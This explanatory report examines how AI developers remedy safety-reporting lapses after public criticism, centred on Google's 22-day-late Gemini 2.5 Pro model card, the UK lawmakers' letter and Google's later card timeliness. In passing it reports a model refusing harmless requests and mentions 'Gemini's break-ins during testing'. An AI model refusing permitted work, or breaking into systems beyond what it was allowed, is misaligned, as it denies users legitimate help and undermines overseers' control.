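# Remediation and changed conduct after public criticism of AI safety lapses

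## What AI developers promised, and what counts as a lapse

Companies that build advanced artificial intelligence publicly promise to test a new model (the trained program inside a product such as a chatbot) before releasing it, to publish the results, and to hold back any system that proves too dangerous. The best-known of these companies are OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI. California and the European Union have recently written parts of these promises into law, but for most of the past decade they were voluntary, and an outsider who thought a company had broken one could do little except say so in public. Some companies responded to such criticism by publishing the missing document, withdrawing the product or rewriting the rule, while others changed nothing.

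Most of these disputes involve a model card, which describes one model, and a safety framework, which sets rules for all of a company's models.

### Model cards and system cards

A model card is a document that a developer publishes with a model to report what the model can do, how the developer tested it and where it falls short. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), most of them at Google, introduced the idea in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, which proposed a record of one or two pages for every released model. Researchers had found that commercial face-recognition systems made far more errors on darker-skinned women than on other people, a problem nobody had noticed until the systems were in use. The proposed card had nine sections, covering basic details (who made the model, when, which version), intended uses, test data, results, ethical considerations and caveats, among other things.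 Its main feature was a breakdown of results by group, such as age, sex or skin type, so that readers could see poor results for some people even when the average was good. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues intended the card for many readers, including policymakers and people affected by a model's decisions, and wrote that it need not disclose proprietary training techniques. Later political promises repeat this reservation.

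Cards for today's large models are much longer and cover other dangers. OpenAI's card for GPT-5 (August 2025) reports red-teaming (attempts to make the model misbehave) by several outside organisations, along with tests of biological risk, hacking and deception. Anthropic's card for Claude 4.5 covers in more depth how the model behaves when it acts on its own. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025), the source for both descriptions, also surveys 100 model cards of all sorts. Technical categories appeared in these cards more than 90% of the time, while the categories that matter most for safety often appeared less than half the time.

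Many developers now call the document a system card, which in principle differs from a model card. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) credits Meta with formalising the idea, on the argument that risk arises in the whole product and its data as well as in the model. GPT-5, for example, passes each question to one of several models, and *Model Cards, System Cards, and Evaluation Reports* explains that OpenAI's card concentrated on only some of them. But developers have not agreed on what the label means. People use the two names almost interchangeably, and the disputes do not depend on which one a company chose.

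An outsider can see whether a model card exists, how long after the model it appeared, which tests it lists and what scores it gives, but cannot tell from the card alone whether the developer ran the tests well or left out an awkward result. Some cards name no tests. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) describes cards for models that anyone can download whose safety sections only warn of harmful output in general terms. *Preventing AI-Generated CSAM Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety* (2026) audited 14 popular image and video generators and found no public card for several, including Midjourney and xAI's Grok Imagine, but it cautions that a company may have safeguards it never documented.

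### Safety frameworks

A safety framework is a developer's policy on which dangerous capabilities it will test for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic calls its version a Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI a Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind a Frontier Safety Framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) divides the ideal framework into four parts: how the company finds risks; how it measures them and how much risk it will accept; which safeguards it will use; and who makes and checks decisions.

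The core of a safety framework is a set of if-then rules. For example, if tests show that a model could help an untrained person make a biological weapon, the framework should already specify the security and safeguards the company needs before it continues, and commit the company to stop if it cannot put them in place. The point of writing the rules early is to make the decision before the company has a finished product and a launch date to protect.

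The framework therefore gives an outsider the rule, and the card gives some evidence of whether the company ran the tests it had promised for a particular model and acted on the results as promised. This check is weaker when the rule is vague, and Stelling and colleagues found that most companies hedge the important steps, including a pause in development, with phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate". It is often unclear who would have the final say. Companies also rewrite their frameworks. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compared successive versions with the companies' accounts of what had changed and found that the accounts left out many changes, so a critic may need a copy of the old version to hold a company to its word.

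### The White House commitments

In July 2023 the Biden administration announced that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had accepted eight voluntary commitments on AI. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined that September. Apple followed in July 2024, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024). xAI is not among the sixteen, which is relevant when critics cite these commitments against it.

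The commitments cover red-teaming, information sharing, cybersecurity, rewards for people who report flaws, the labelling of AI-generated content, research on harm to society, and work on problems such as climate change. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that only the sixth requires a company to publish anything. In that commitment, set out in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the companies promised to publish a report on every significant new public release within the commitments' scope. The report should include the safety evaluations (including those of dangerous capabilities, so far as a company can responsibly disclose them), limitations that affect where people should use the model, the model's effects on fairness and bias, and the results of adversarial tests of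 whether it is fit for deployment.

The list is usefully detailed, but it has no deadline. A company that has published nothing two months after a launch can say the report is on its way, and it may still be complying with the clause as written. The natural objection is that a report on whether a model was fit to deploy is not much use to people who have already been relying on it for two months.

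The scope of the promise is even less clear. For the July signatories, it covers only models more powerful than "the current industry frontier", with GPT-4 and Claude 2 among the examples. If "current" means July 2023, the promise covers nearly every flagship model since then. If it means the day of release, a company whose new model is the second best in the world owes no report. For the companies that joined in September, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) sets the threshold at each company's own most advanced model. So on the second reading of "current", the much smaller Cohere owes a report whenever it releases a model more powerful than its previous best, while Google owes one only when its new model is more powerful than any existing model.

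O'Brien and Miller, who reported on the July announcement of the commitments, noted that the companies had not specified who would audit the technology or hold them to account. Two years later, Wang and colleagues made the same complaint, and the companies averaged 53% on the researchers' test of compliance. The commitments had no expiry date. The companies intended them to last until regulation covered substantially the same issues, and they stayed in place after the Trump administration rescinded Biden's executive order on AI.

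### The Seoul commitments

The British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The sixteen original signatories were a more international group than the White House's and included Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu.ai from China. xAI also signed. The governments later added more organisations, bringing the total to twenty. The most recent additions were in February 2025, according to the update note on the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

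"Frontier AI" here means highly capable general-purpose systems that match or exceed the most advanced ones in existence. The *Frontier AI Safety Commitments* (2024), reproduced in full by AGORA, centre on a promise that each signatory would publish a safety framework on severe risks by the next AI summit, held in France in February 2025. The framework would set thresholds beyond which a risk becomes intolerable and explain what the company would do on reaching one. In the extreme case, the company would not develop or deploy the model at all.

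Three further clauses concern openness. The signatories promised to be publicly transparent about how they carry out the preceding commitments, except where this would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". Each company judges for itself what is disproportionate. They also promised to explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in assessing their models, so a company that involves no outsiders can comply by saying so. Finally, they promised to publicly announce and explain any change to their approach, so a signatory that quietly weakens its framework breaches the commitments, whatever the merits of the new version.

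The Seoul text is less detailed about reports on individual models. Its list of current best practices, which the signatories affirm, repeats the heading of the White House clause but leaves out what a report should contain. Critics therefore have a stronger case if they cite the White House text for a missing model card and the Seoul text for a missing framework. Many cite both, along with the G7's October 2023 code of conduct, which has a similar clause on public reporting.

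### Broken promises, harmful products and vague words

A lapse is conduct by a developer that falls short of its own safety promise or of a standard it claimed to meet. Public criticism is a complaint, made openly, about something specific that a named developer did or failed to do. Lawsuits, fines and private letters from regulators are separate pressures, but they tend to coincide with public criticism, which makes it hard to say which of them led the company to change.

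A lapse is clearest when a developer misses a deadline it agreed to. The companies that signed the Seoul commitments promised to publish a safety framework by the summit in France. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that eight of the twenty signatories, including all three Chinese companies, still had not done so by late 2025. This is a lapse even if a signatory builds nothing close enough to the frontier to need a framework, because it had promised to publish one.

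A harmful product failure, such as a chatbot insulting its users or an image generator undressing people in photographs, counts as a lapse when it exposes a gap between what the company had claimed and what it had done. The company might have claimed, for example, that it had tested for the problem or that its filters would block it. A harmful failure is not a lapse if the company tested carefully, published everything and still missed the flaw. This distinction is harder to apply to the companies that signed the White House commitments, because the preamble includes a duty to make sure that products are safe before the public gets them. Read literally, that duty makes every harmful product a broken promise, which nobody can have meant.

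Some promises are too vague for anyone to judge whether they have been broken. The White House signatories "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams". In mid-2024 OpenAI dissolved its superalignment team, which had worked on how people could keep control of AI systems more capable than themselves. Whether this broke the promise is arguable, and *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) records that it set off no accountability mechanism. Wang and colleagues had the same difficulty when they tried to score the companies. They found no criteria in the commitments for deciding whether a company had done enough, and had to break the text into 30 yes-or-no questions of their own.

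Whether an omission is a lapse also depends on what the company promised, so companies that promise more are easier to fault. Midjourney publishes no card for its image generator, but it signed neither the White House commitments nor the original Seoul list, so the omission breaks no promise in either. xAI did sign at Seoul, so the lack of a card for Grok Imagine is at least arguably a lapse, though xAI could answer that the Seoul text covers only general-purpose systems and an image generator is not one.

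### Who does the criticising

The critics differ in what they can see and what they want. Reporters can question a company and print its answer or report that it gave none, as Nolan and Kahn (2025) did for *Fortune* in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*. Watchdog groups compare documents. The Midas Project, a nonprofit, logs edits to AI companies' policies, including unannounced ones, and SaferAI, where Stelling and colleagues did their work, scores frameworks against practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Researchers at rival companies know what a proper test looks like, but they also have an interest in embarrassing a competitor. Lawmakers can respond to a complaint with a bill. Former staff know what happened inside a company, but their contracts may prevent them from talking about it. All of these critics can spot a missing document more easily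 than a poor one. *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, an early commentary on the Seoul text, argued that hardly anyone was checking what existing frameworks contained, so a company could publish a nearly meaningless one and people might not notice.

### Kinds of remedy

A remedy is anything that a developer does in answer to a lapse, whether or not it works. Developers have tried at least eight kinds:

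- Late publication. The company releases the missing card or report when the model is already in use. OpenAI did this in early 2025 with Deep Research, its research tool, whose system card came out weeks after the launch, as Nolan and Kahn report.
- Substitute disclosure. The company publishes something other than what critics asked for, such as a web page of test scores in place of a full card.
- Withdrawal of the product or of one feature, for good or until the company has repaired it.
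- Rewritten rules. The company changes the internal policy that allowed the conduct. It can also loosen a public promise until the conduct no longer breaks it, which ends the lapse on paper.
- Cancelled contract terms, chiefly clauses that kept departing staff from criticising the company.
- New oversight bodies. A committee or board gains the task of reviewing safety decisions, with or without the power to stop a release.
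- New frameworks, from companies that had none or had only a draft.
- Pauses in training or in release.

These remedies vary widely in cost. Publishing a late document costs little, while pausing training leaves expensive computers idle and lets rivals catch up. Any of them may satisfy the critics who complained. It is harder to tell whether the criticism has changed how the company will behave with its next model, since the company may have planned the change before anyone complained and may drop it once public attention fades.

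There are good reasons both to expect public criticism to change how AI companies behave and to doubt that it will. Stelling and colleagues cite research suggesting that AI companies often respond to public assessment, particularly where their reputation affects hiring or relations with regulators. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* emphasizes that safety work is a cost rivals can undercut, so competition tends to erode commitments. The cases need to show whether public criticism has deterred later lapses, by the criticized company or by others that watched, or has only led companies to fix each lapse after it was criticized.

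## How to tell a lasting change from a cosmetic repair

When a developer publishes a missing report, outsiders cannot yet tell whether it has changed how it works or only dealt with the complaint. Sociologists have studied this problem since the 1970s in organisations such as schools and town councils, and their work explains why a new rule or committee is weak evidence that conduct has changed.

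### Rules on paper and daily practice

An organisation's formal structure is its departments, posts, written goals and policies. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, argued that much of this structure exists because the law, the professions or public opinion expect a respectable organisation to have it. The usual assumption had been that it exists to coordinate people's daily work. When safety becomes a public issue, for example, companies set up safety programmes and gain trust and resources by doing so, even if the programmes make nothing safer.

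Formal structure adopted to gain legitimacy often gets in the way of the work, and strict enforcement would create a public record of every failure to follow the rules. So organisations keep their formal structure separate from their actual work, which Meyer and Rowan called decoupling. They leave goals vague, turn inspection into a ceremony and track activity instead of results ("Hospitals treat, not cure, patients"). People inside and outside assume good faith and avoid looking too closely. An organisation can also promise reform, but Meyer and Rowan thought this only a partial solution, because promising reform means admitting that the current structure is inadequate.

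Brunsson's *Organizing for Inconsistencies* (1986) took the idea further with studies of Swedish local government. He treated talk, decisions and products as separate outputs that an organisation can use to satisfy groups with incompatible demands. In one city, the voters wanted large investments, but the council could afford only one. Before an election, the leading politicians ranked 44 projects, put a new school first and campaigned on building it. A few weeks after the election they ranked it next to last, and the following year the city built a town hall.

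A cosmetic repair can be sincere. Brunsson observed that contradictions between what an organization says, decides and does arise easily when different groups are responsible for each, and in an AI company the people who write the safety policy may have no say over launch dates. In *Faking it or muddling through?*, Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012) studied 17 multinational companies through 359 interviews and found that companies under identical pressure separated policy from practice in different ways, some intentional and some not.

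Technology companies show the same pattern. Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, interviewed 25 people, most of them current or former ethics staff at technology companies. The ethics staff's colleagues were friendly and said they wanted to help, but proposals that might delay a launch tended not to be adopted, and constant reorganisation broke up the working relationships that ethics staff relied on. The sample is small, and many people refused to be interviewed, some because of non-disclosure agreements. Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026), in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, reviewed 161 studies and similarly found that companies have adopted more guidelines, toolkits and policies, while the staff who should apply them often lack training and support.

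A rule adopted for show can still be useful. *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024) accepts that when a company's policies are decoupled from its practices, nobody is accountable for turning principles into outcomes, but adds that individual employees can narrow the gap by acting on the values the company has announced. They can quote a policy in meetings even if it began as public relations, which is one reason to wait before judging a remedy.

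### Four definitions

Remediation is durable if the remedy is still in force at least a year after the developer adopted it and applies to new products as well as the one critics complained about. A rule that remains on the website but that staff ignore is not in force.

A cosmetic repair answers the criticism but leaves the conduct behind it unchanged. The same measure, such as a new committee, can be cosmetic or genuine depending on whether conduct changes. *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (2025) makes the same point about "ethics washing", the pretence of ethical concern, which differs from genuine action in that the principles never become regular practice. A remedy that changes conduct for a few months and then lapses is more than cosmetic, but it is not a lasting change.

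Recurrence is a later lapse by the same developer that is of the same kind or has the same cause. A lapse of the same kind is easy to see, as when a second model comes out without a report, but a shared cause is harder to see. If a rushed launch schedule leads to a missing report in March and an untested image feature in September, the second lapse is a recurrence, but an outsider may never learn about the schedule.

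Attribution is the question of whether criticism caused a change or the change would have happened anyway. The answer can be somewhere in between. For example, criticism may lead a company to make a planned change two months early.

### Six checks on a remedy

The first test of a remedy is whether it addresses the lapse itself or only something related. If a developer released a model without a safety report, publishing the report addresses part of the lapse, and publishing later reports on time addresses the rest. Funding a university safety centre addresses neither part, however good the centre is.

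A remedy's wording determines how far it binds the developer. To compare versions of safety frameworks, Zhu ranked commitments from "must" down to "may", and counted a plain statement of practice, such as "we test every model", as the strongest kind. A developer can keep its "must" and still promise less by narrowing the range of models covered, raising the threshold that triggers a test, or removing the consequence of a bad result. Zhu counted dropping an item from a list as a real change if the list began with "including", but not if it began with "for example".

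The next check is whether an outsider can verify the remedy. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* describes the usual arrangement, in which companies define safety, judge whether they have met their own definition and interpret the results. Outsiders can check a publication date, but they cannot check a promise to test more thoroughly unless the developer gives them access, which is why researchers cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) argue for third-party audits. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) also presents audits as an answer to public suspicion of "safety-washing". However, companies do not always act on what auditors find. In a survey cited by Ali and colleagues, 80% of people who audit algorithms said they had made recommendations that the client never carried out.

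Brunsson pointed out that organisations find it much easier to be inconsistent in what they say and decide than in what they produce, since products take money and coordinated work. A remedy that delays a launch is therefore better evidence of lasting change than one that adds a page to a website. This evidence isn't conclusive, because some good remedies take almost no money or work, and a company can spend heavily on the wrong thing.

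The last two checks are whether the remedy covers the next product and whether it is still in force a year later. The first check is most informative when the next product comes from a different team or is of a different kind, because a rule that governs only chatbots may not be extended to an image generator. A year is an arbitrary interval, but it gives press attention time to pass. Brunsson followed one town, which he called Runtown, for eight years and watched it alternate between periods of public argument, when the council made decisions it did not carry out, and periods of quiet action. Someone who judged the council by its decisions during a period of argument would have overestimated how much it was changing.

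These two checks decide whether a remedy is durable. The other four are useful mainly as predictions before the year is up.

A remedy can pass all six checks and still fail to make anyone safer. Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, distinguished the familiar gap between policy and practice from a gap between means and ends, in which an organisation follows its policy but the policy does not achieve its purpose. They expected the second gap to become more common as demands for transparency grow, and warned that it can leave organisations in "a state of perpetual reform". Athanasopoulou, Marti and colleagues (2024), in *How Companies Restrain Means–Ends Decoupling*, give the example of Nestlé, which made substantive efforts to monitor and remedy child labour in its supply chain but years later had still not substantially reduced it on cocoa farms. Outside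 monitoring helps much more with the first gap than with the second. Public criticism may therefore get AI developers to publish reports on time but do little to improve the tests in them.

### Three invented developers

The definitions are easier to judge on simple cases where the facts are clear. The three developers below are hypothetical, and each has just faced public criticism for releasing a model without a safety report.

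| | Alder | Birch | Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response | Publishes the report three weeks late and the next five on time | Publishes a full safety policy and breaks it within a month | Withdraws its safety promises |
| Deals with the lapse? | Yes | On paper | No |
| Binds the developer? | No, there is no written rule | Yes | No |
| Can outsiders verify it? | Yes, from the dates | Yes | Only that the promises have gone |
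| Cost | Small | Small so far | None |
| Covers the next product? | Yes, five times | No | No |
| In force after a year? | Yes, if the five releases span a year | The text, perhaps | There is nothing to be in force |

Alder has the best record despite making the least impressive announcement. If its five punctual releases cover a year or more, they show durable remediation, even though Alder never wrote down a rule. However, Alder could stop publishing on time at any point without breaking a promise.

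Birch is the kind of organisation that Meyer and Rowan described. Its policy is a cosmetic repair, and a breach of the policy counts as a recurrence if it is another missing report. Still, the policy made the breach easy to spot, and critics can now quote Birch's own words. An observer who read only the text would have rated Birch above Alder.

A simple before-and-after count of lapses would make Cedar the most successful of the three. A developer that promises and claims nothing cannot commit a lapse, so Cedar's count falls to zero even though it publishes no reports. Such a count would also reward any company that answered criticism by promising less. Judging later releases against the promise in force when the critics complained avoids this problem, and Cedar then fails at every release. This rule can be unfair to a developer that drops a promise for good reason, for example because the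 promised test turned out to measure nothing useful, so evaluators should also consider the developer's reasons.

### Did the criticism cause the change?

Alder's five punctual reports show that its conduct was good after the criticism, but not why. Four kinds of evidence can help answer that question, and people usually look at timing first.

Timing is weak evidence that criticism caused a remedy, because most remedies would be due at about that time anyway. If Alder had planned to publish its report three weeks after launch and reporters complained in the second week, the report would look like a response to the complaint. Several pressures also tend to arrive together, as when a newspaper story, a senator's letter and a new law all fall in one month. Athanasopoulou and colleagues interviewed managers at four multinationals in heavily regulated industries, who ranked regulation ahead of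 pressure from society as an influence on their companies' conduct. Zhu compared framework revisions from before and after a California disclosure law took effect in January 2026, but the numbers were too small to support any claim about cause.

Timing is also a problem, because critics complain when things are at their worst, and a bad period is often followed by a better one whether or not anybody complains. If Alder were late with one report in six, purely at random, the five reports after any late one would all be on time about 40% of the time.

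Prior plans are more informative, because a dated draft or an earlier public commitment can show that the change was already coming. Brunsson described how local government officials who had finished a project, or wanted to carry one out, would try to persuade politicians to pass a decision describing it. Similarly, a company can respond to critics by announcing a change its engineers had already scheduled. The evidence that critics caused the change is much stronger if the company had publicly refused to make it and reversed itself a week after an outcry, because the refusal shows what it had planned.

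Internal statements, such as leaked messages, court documents and the accounts of former staff, can settle the matter when they exist. Public explanations deserve more caution, because a company may credit its critics to look responsive, or deny their influence to avoid inviting more criticism.

The criticised company can be roughly compared with rivals that escaped criticism. If the rivals improved equally over the same period, something common to the industry, such as a new law, may explain the change. But they may also have improved because they saw what happened to the criticised company. Researchers call this general deterrence, as opposed to specific deterrence, which is the effect of a penalty on the later conduct of the company that suffered it. Where general deterrence is strong, the criticised company looks no better than its rivals, so the criticism seems to have had no effect.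 Crilly and colleagues also found that companies respond differently to the same pressure, so a single rival is a poor guide to what the criticised company would have done without the criticism.

### What one company's releases can prove

Suppose a developer released six models before the criticism and six after it. Three of the first six lacked a timely report, but only one of the second six did. The failure rate fell from 50% to 17%, which looks like a success.

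If the criticism had no effect and the four late reports were scattered at random among the twelve releases, a result at least as good as the observed one would occur about 27% of the time. There are 924 ways to choose which six releases come after the criticism. In 28 of them, none of the late reports falls in that group, and in 224 exactly one does, so 252 of the 924 give a result at least as good. This is a one-sided exact test, one-sided because it counts only results that favour improvement. The usual, somewhat arbitrary, standard for ruling out chance is 5%.

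A larger change is stronger evidence. If all six releases before the criticism lacked a timely report and none of the six afterwards did, only one of the 924 possible arrangements fits, or about 0.1%. Chance is then a poor explanation, but the test cannot distinguish the effect of the criticism from that of a new law or a new head of safety in the same month.

Both figures also make the evidence of change look somewhat stronger than it is. The test treats the releases as independent, although the same managers may have made one decision that governed several of them. Zhu gives a similar warning about changes to safety frameworks, many of which come from a single revision. The test also assumes that the criticism came at an arbitrary moment, but a run of late reports prompts critics to speak.

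Six releases on each side are too few to reveal anything but a very large effect, so a result of 27% does not mean that the criticism failed. With the same failure rates, the figure is still about 10% with twelve releases on each side, and it takes eighteen on each side to bring it below 5%. A developer that released six models a year would need three years of releases before the criticism and three after. In those six years its managers, its products and the law would probably have changed as well, so one company's record can seldom prove deterrence.

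## Google's late model cards for Gemini 2.5

The best-documented case of a late model card is Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google released in March 2025 without one. Google published a short card 22 days later and expanded it within two weeks, but did not tell the press until August which outsiders had tested the model.

### Twenty-two days without a card

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025. It labelled the model "Experimental" but advertised it as ahead of rival models by "meaningful margins". TIME later reported that Google opened the model to all of its hundreds of millions of free users within days. Criticism began the same week. The newsletter Transformer called the release one of the most irresponsible in recent memory and noted that Google's announcement did not contain the word "safety". Google DeepMind, the division that builds Gemini, had not replied to the newsletter's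 request for comment by the time of publication.

On 2 April a Google DeepMind spokesperson told *Fortune* that the company had tested the model before release and that a safety report and model cards were "forthcoming". A day later Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch that there was no card yet because the release was experimental. The card was still missing when Nolan and Kahn published their article on 9 April. They had asked Google whether the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, or its American counterpart had examined the model. Google did not answer, although it had given the UK institute earlier generations of Gemini.

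Google published its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) on 16 April. Much of its half-dozen pages covered matters other than safety, such as the chips used for training and test scores against models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and DeepSeek. Google reported five automated safety scores, but only as changes from an older model, Gemini 1.5 Pro. For example, it reported that violations of its content rules in text had fallen by 3.6%, but not how often either model broke the rules. The main safety limitations it named were that the model refused some harmless requests and could sound "preachy" when it refused.

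Google listed tests under its Frontier Safety Framework among the evaluations it ran before release, but gave no results for them and promised a separate report "coming soon". It also gave no results from human red-teaming and did not mention any outside testers.

Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called this "meager documentation" and offered two possible explanations (Kahn and Nolan, 2025, *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*). Google might not have finished its safety tests when it released the model, or it might have finished them and decided to withhold the results until the model reached all its users.

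### What the revisions added

On 28 April, 34 days after the release, Google replaced the card with a 17-page version that included results for specific dangerous capabilities. It revised the card again on 9 May to cover an updated model. That version, the *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), describes the framework's critical capability levels, at which a model may pose a significant risk of severe harm unless Google adds safeguards. Google sets an alert threshold well below each level as an early warning. If a model stays under the threshold, Google assumes that no model it develops before the next round of tests will reach the critical level.

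Gemini 2.5 Pro reached none of the critical levels. In biology it gave more detailed and accurate answers than its predecessors, but it did not consistently get a would-be attacker through the hardest steps. On a set of machine-learning research tasks it achieved roughly 10–30% of what human experts do. On a new hacking benchmark it solved 6 of 8 easy challenges, 11 of 28 medium ones and 4 of 12 hard ones. Google judged that the model's hacking skills crossed the alert threshold for one of its two cyber levels, and thought a revised model might reach the level itself within months. Google said it was speeding up its safeguards in response. The cyber alert was probably the most important finding in the document. The public had been using the model for almost five weeks before Google published any such results.

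Readers would notice some smaller changes only by comparing the versions. In April Google wrote that it had held its evaluations "prior to release", but the equivalent sentence in May lacks those words, and the separate section on the framework tests doesn't say when Google ran them. There may be an innocent reason, since the May card covered two versions of the model. Google also dropped its April promise to publish dangerous-capability reports at regular intervals. It had rescored the March model with newer tests, too. The model's gain in following instructions safely shrank from 12.6% to 4.3%, while its reduction in text violations grew from 3.6% to 7%. Google's warning that the old and new figures were not comparable is fair, but it shows how little anyone could have learned from the first five scores.

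In June Google updated the card again and published *Gemini 2.5* (2025), a technical report on the whole family of models. PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of the most powerful AI systems, says in its timeline *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises* that Google had referred to "third party external testers" since 28 April, but that none of its later reports named them or stated whether any government had taken part.

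The May card omitted more than names. In its section on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, Google reported only its own results. Google did not run open-ended expert tests on chemical risks and noted that the outside testers covered chemistry, so readers had no open-ended results on chemical weapons.

### The "experimental release" defence

Google never accepted that it had broken a promise. In April a spokesperson told Kahn and Nolan that any suggestion it had reneged on its commitments was "inaccurate", and that Google would publish one fuller report per model family. In August the company told TIME that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including those from Seoul, and that its models undergo "rigorous safety checks". Its defence depended on the more specific claims that the release was experimental and that Google had already tested the model.

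Doshi explained that Google uses experimental releases to put a model out in a limited way, collect feedback and improve it before the production launch, when it publishes the card. There is a reasonable case for this, because a developer that is still changing a model would otherwise have to document something it may replace within weeks, and Google did release a new version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in early May. But the March release wasn't limited, since Google had opened the model to all its free users because, as it wrote on X, it wanted to reach more people "asap". Google also showed that it could document a changing model quickly when it updated the card on 9 May for the May version, numbered 05-06.

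The claim about testing is harder to judge. The spokesperson's examples of pre-release testing were development evaluations and assurance evaluations, which Google runs on every model and which mostly concern its content rules. Neither is a framework test for dangerous capabilities. The May card suggests why Google might have released the model before finishing the framework tests. Its tests of Gemini 2.0 had left it confident that 2.5 was unlikely to reach a critical level, and on that reasoning it could have finished them after the release without breaking its own rules. The prediction was correct, although the new model did cross an alert threshold. However, Google did not give the dates of the tests, so outsiders cannot rule out Bankston's first explanation.

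Whether the charge of reneging was "inaccurate" depends on which promise the critics cite. The White House text has no deadline, and even PauseAI accuses Google of violating only the spirit of the Seoul promise to assess risks before deployment. PauseAI's firmer charge concerns the promise to explain what role outsiders, including governments, play in assessing a model. Google had avoided that subject even when reporters asked about it directly, and the "experimental" label and the claim of prior testing don't address that charge.

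### The lawmakers' letter

On 29 August 2025 PauseAI published an open letter in which 60 members of the UK Parliament, including the former defence secretary Des Browne, accused Google DeepMind of "a troubling breach of trust". *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025) lists the letter's three demands: that Google define deployment as the moment when the public can use a model, publish safety reports on a fixed timetable for all future releases, and name the government bodies and other outsiders who test each model and the dates of their tests.

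Steven Croft, the Bishop of Oxford and another signatory, compared Google to a carmaker that asks the public to report back when the brakes fail. Joseph Miller, the director of PauseAI UK, said his group had other companies in mind too and had picked Google because it was nearby (DeepMind is based in London). Google's delay was not unusual, as OpenAI's delay with Deep Research had also been 22 days.

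Google's published reply did not offer a timetable or a new definition of deployment. Google did tell *TIME* that the model had been tested by the UK AI Security Institute and by outside experts including Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. It also said that the institute had received Gemini 2.5 Pro only after the release on 25 March. The institute's findings therefore cannot have influenced the decision to release the model. *TIME* gave no dates for the other three.

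### What Google had already planned

The first card is weak evidence that criticism works, because Google promised it on 2 April, before most of the criticism. Nolan and Kahn's article came a week later, and the letter almost five months later. Google was already under some pressure, since it made the promise in answer to a reporter and after Transformer's complaint.

The timing of the card is slightly better evidence. Doshi had tied it to the production launch, but Google published it while the model was still a preview, so criticism may have brought a planned document forward by some weeks. However, "production launch" is a loose phrase, and she may have meant the preview. Google had also promised the dangerous-capability results on 16 April, a day before Kahn and Nolan reported the complaints about the thin card.

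Criticism is much more likely to have led Google to name its testers than to publish the model card itself. Google had left direct questions about government testing unanswered in April and kept the names out of every revision of the card. It supplied them when *TIME* was reporting on a letter from 60 lawmakers. Google had shown no sign of planning to do so, although the information was available all along.

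### Cards for later models

If Google had fixed only that one lapse, we would expect its later models to have been released without cards too. The card dates below come from Google DeepMind's own list, *Model cards*, except the date of the first Gemini 2.5 Pro card.

| Model | Release | Card | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | 16 April 2025 | 22 days |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | 1 August 2025 | 1 August 2025 | None |
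| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 18 November 2025 | None |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 17 December 2025 | 17 December 2025 | None |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 February 2026 | 19 February 2026 | None |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 2 September 2026 | 2 September 2026 | None |
| Gemini 4 Argon, vetted users only | 30 September 2026 | 13 October 2026 | Up to 13 days |
| Gemini 4 Argon, general release | 13 October 2026 | 13 October 2026 | None |

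The list shows only the date of each card's latest update, so a card may have been published before its listed date but not after it. Gemini 2.5 Pro's card, for instance, is listed as 27 June 2025. If the listed date matches the model's release date, the card was out by that day. Two models missing from the table fit the same pattern. The card for Gemini 3.7 Flash is dated 13 August 2026, a day before the model joined Google's AI Mode search, and the card for Gemini 3.5 Flash is dated 19 May, the month of its launch at Google's I/O conference, as reported in Search Engine Journal's *Google Adds Gemini 4 Argon To AI Mode*.

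Gemini 3 Deep Think may be an exception. It has no separate entry, although the reasoning mode it succeeded received its own card in August 2025. Google may regard the Gemini 3 Pro card as covering it.

Google has published cards on time for more than a year and across several product lines, which meets the definition of durable remediation. Other lapses, such as the failure of Gemini's image generator and Gemini's break-ins during testing, are of a different kind. Google's record looks much like that of the invented developer Alder, including the lack of a written rule. The law may partly explain the timely publication. The European Union's duties for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, and California's disclosure law followed in January 2026. Only the Deep Think card came before both. It was published one day before the European duties began, when Google would already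 have been preparing for them.

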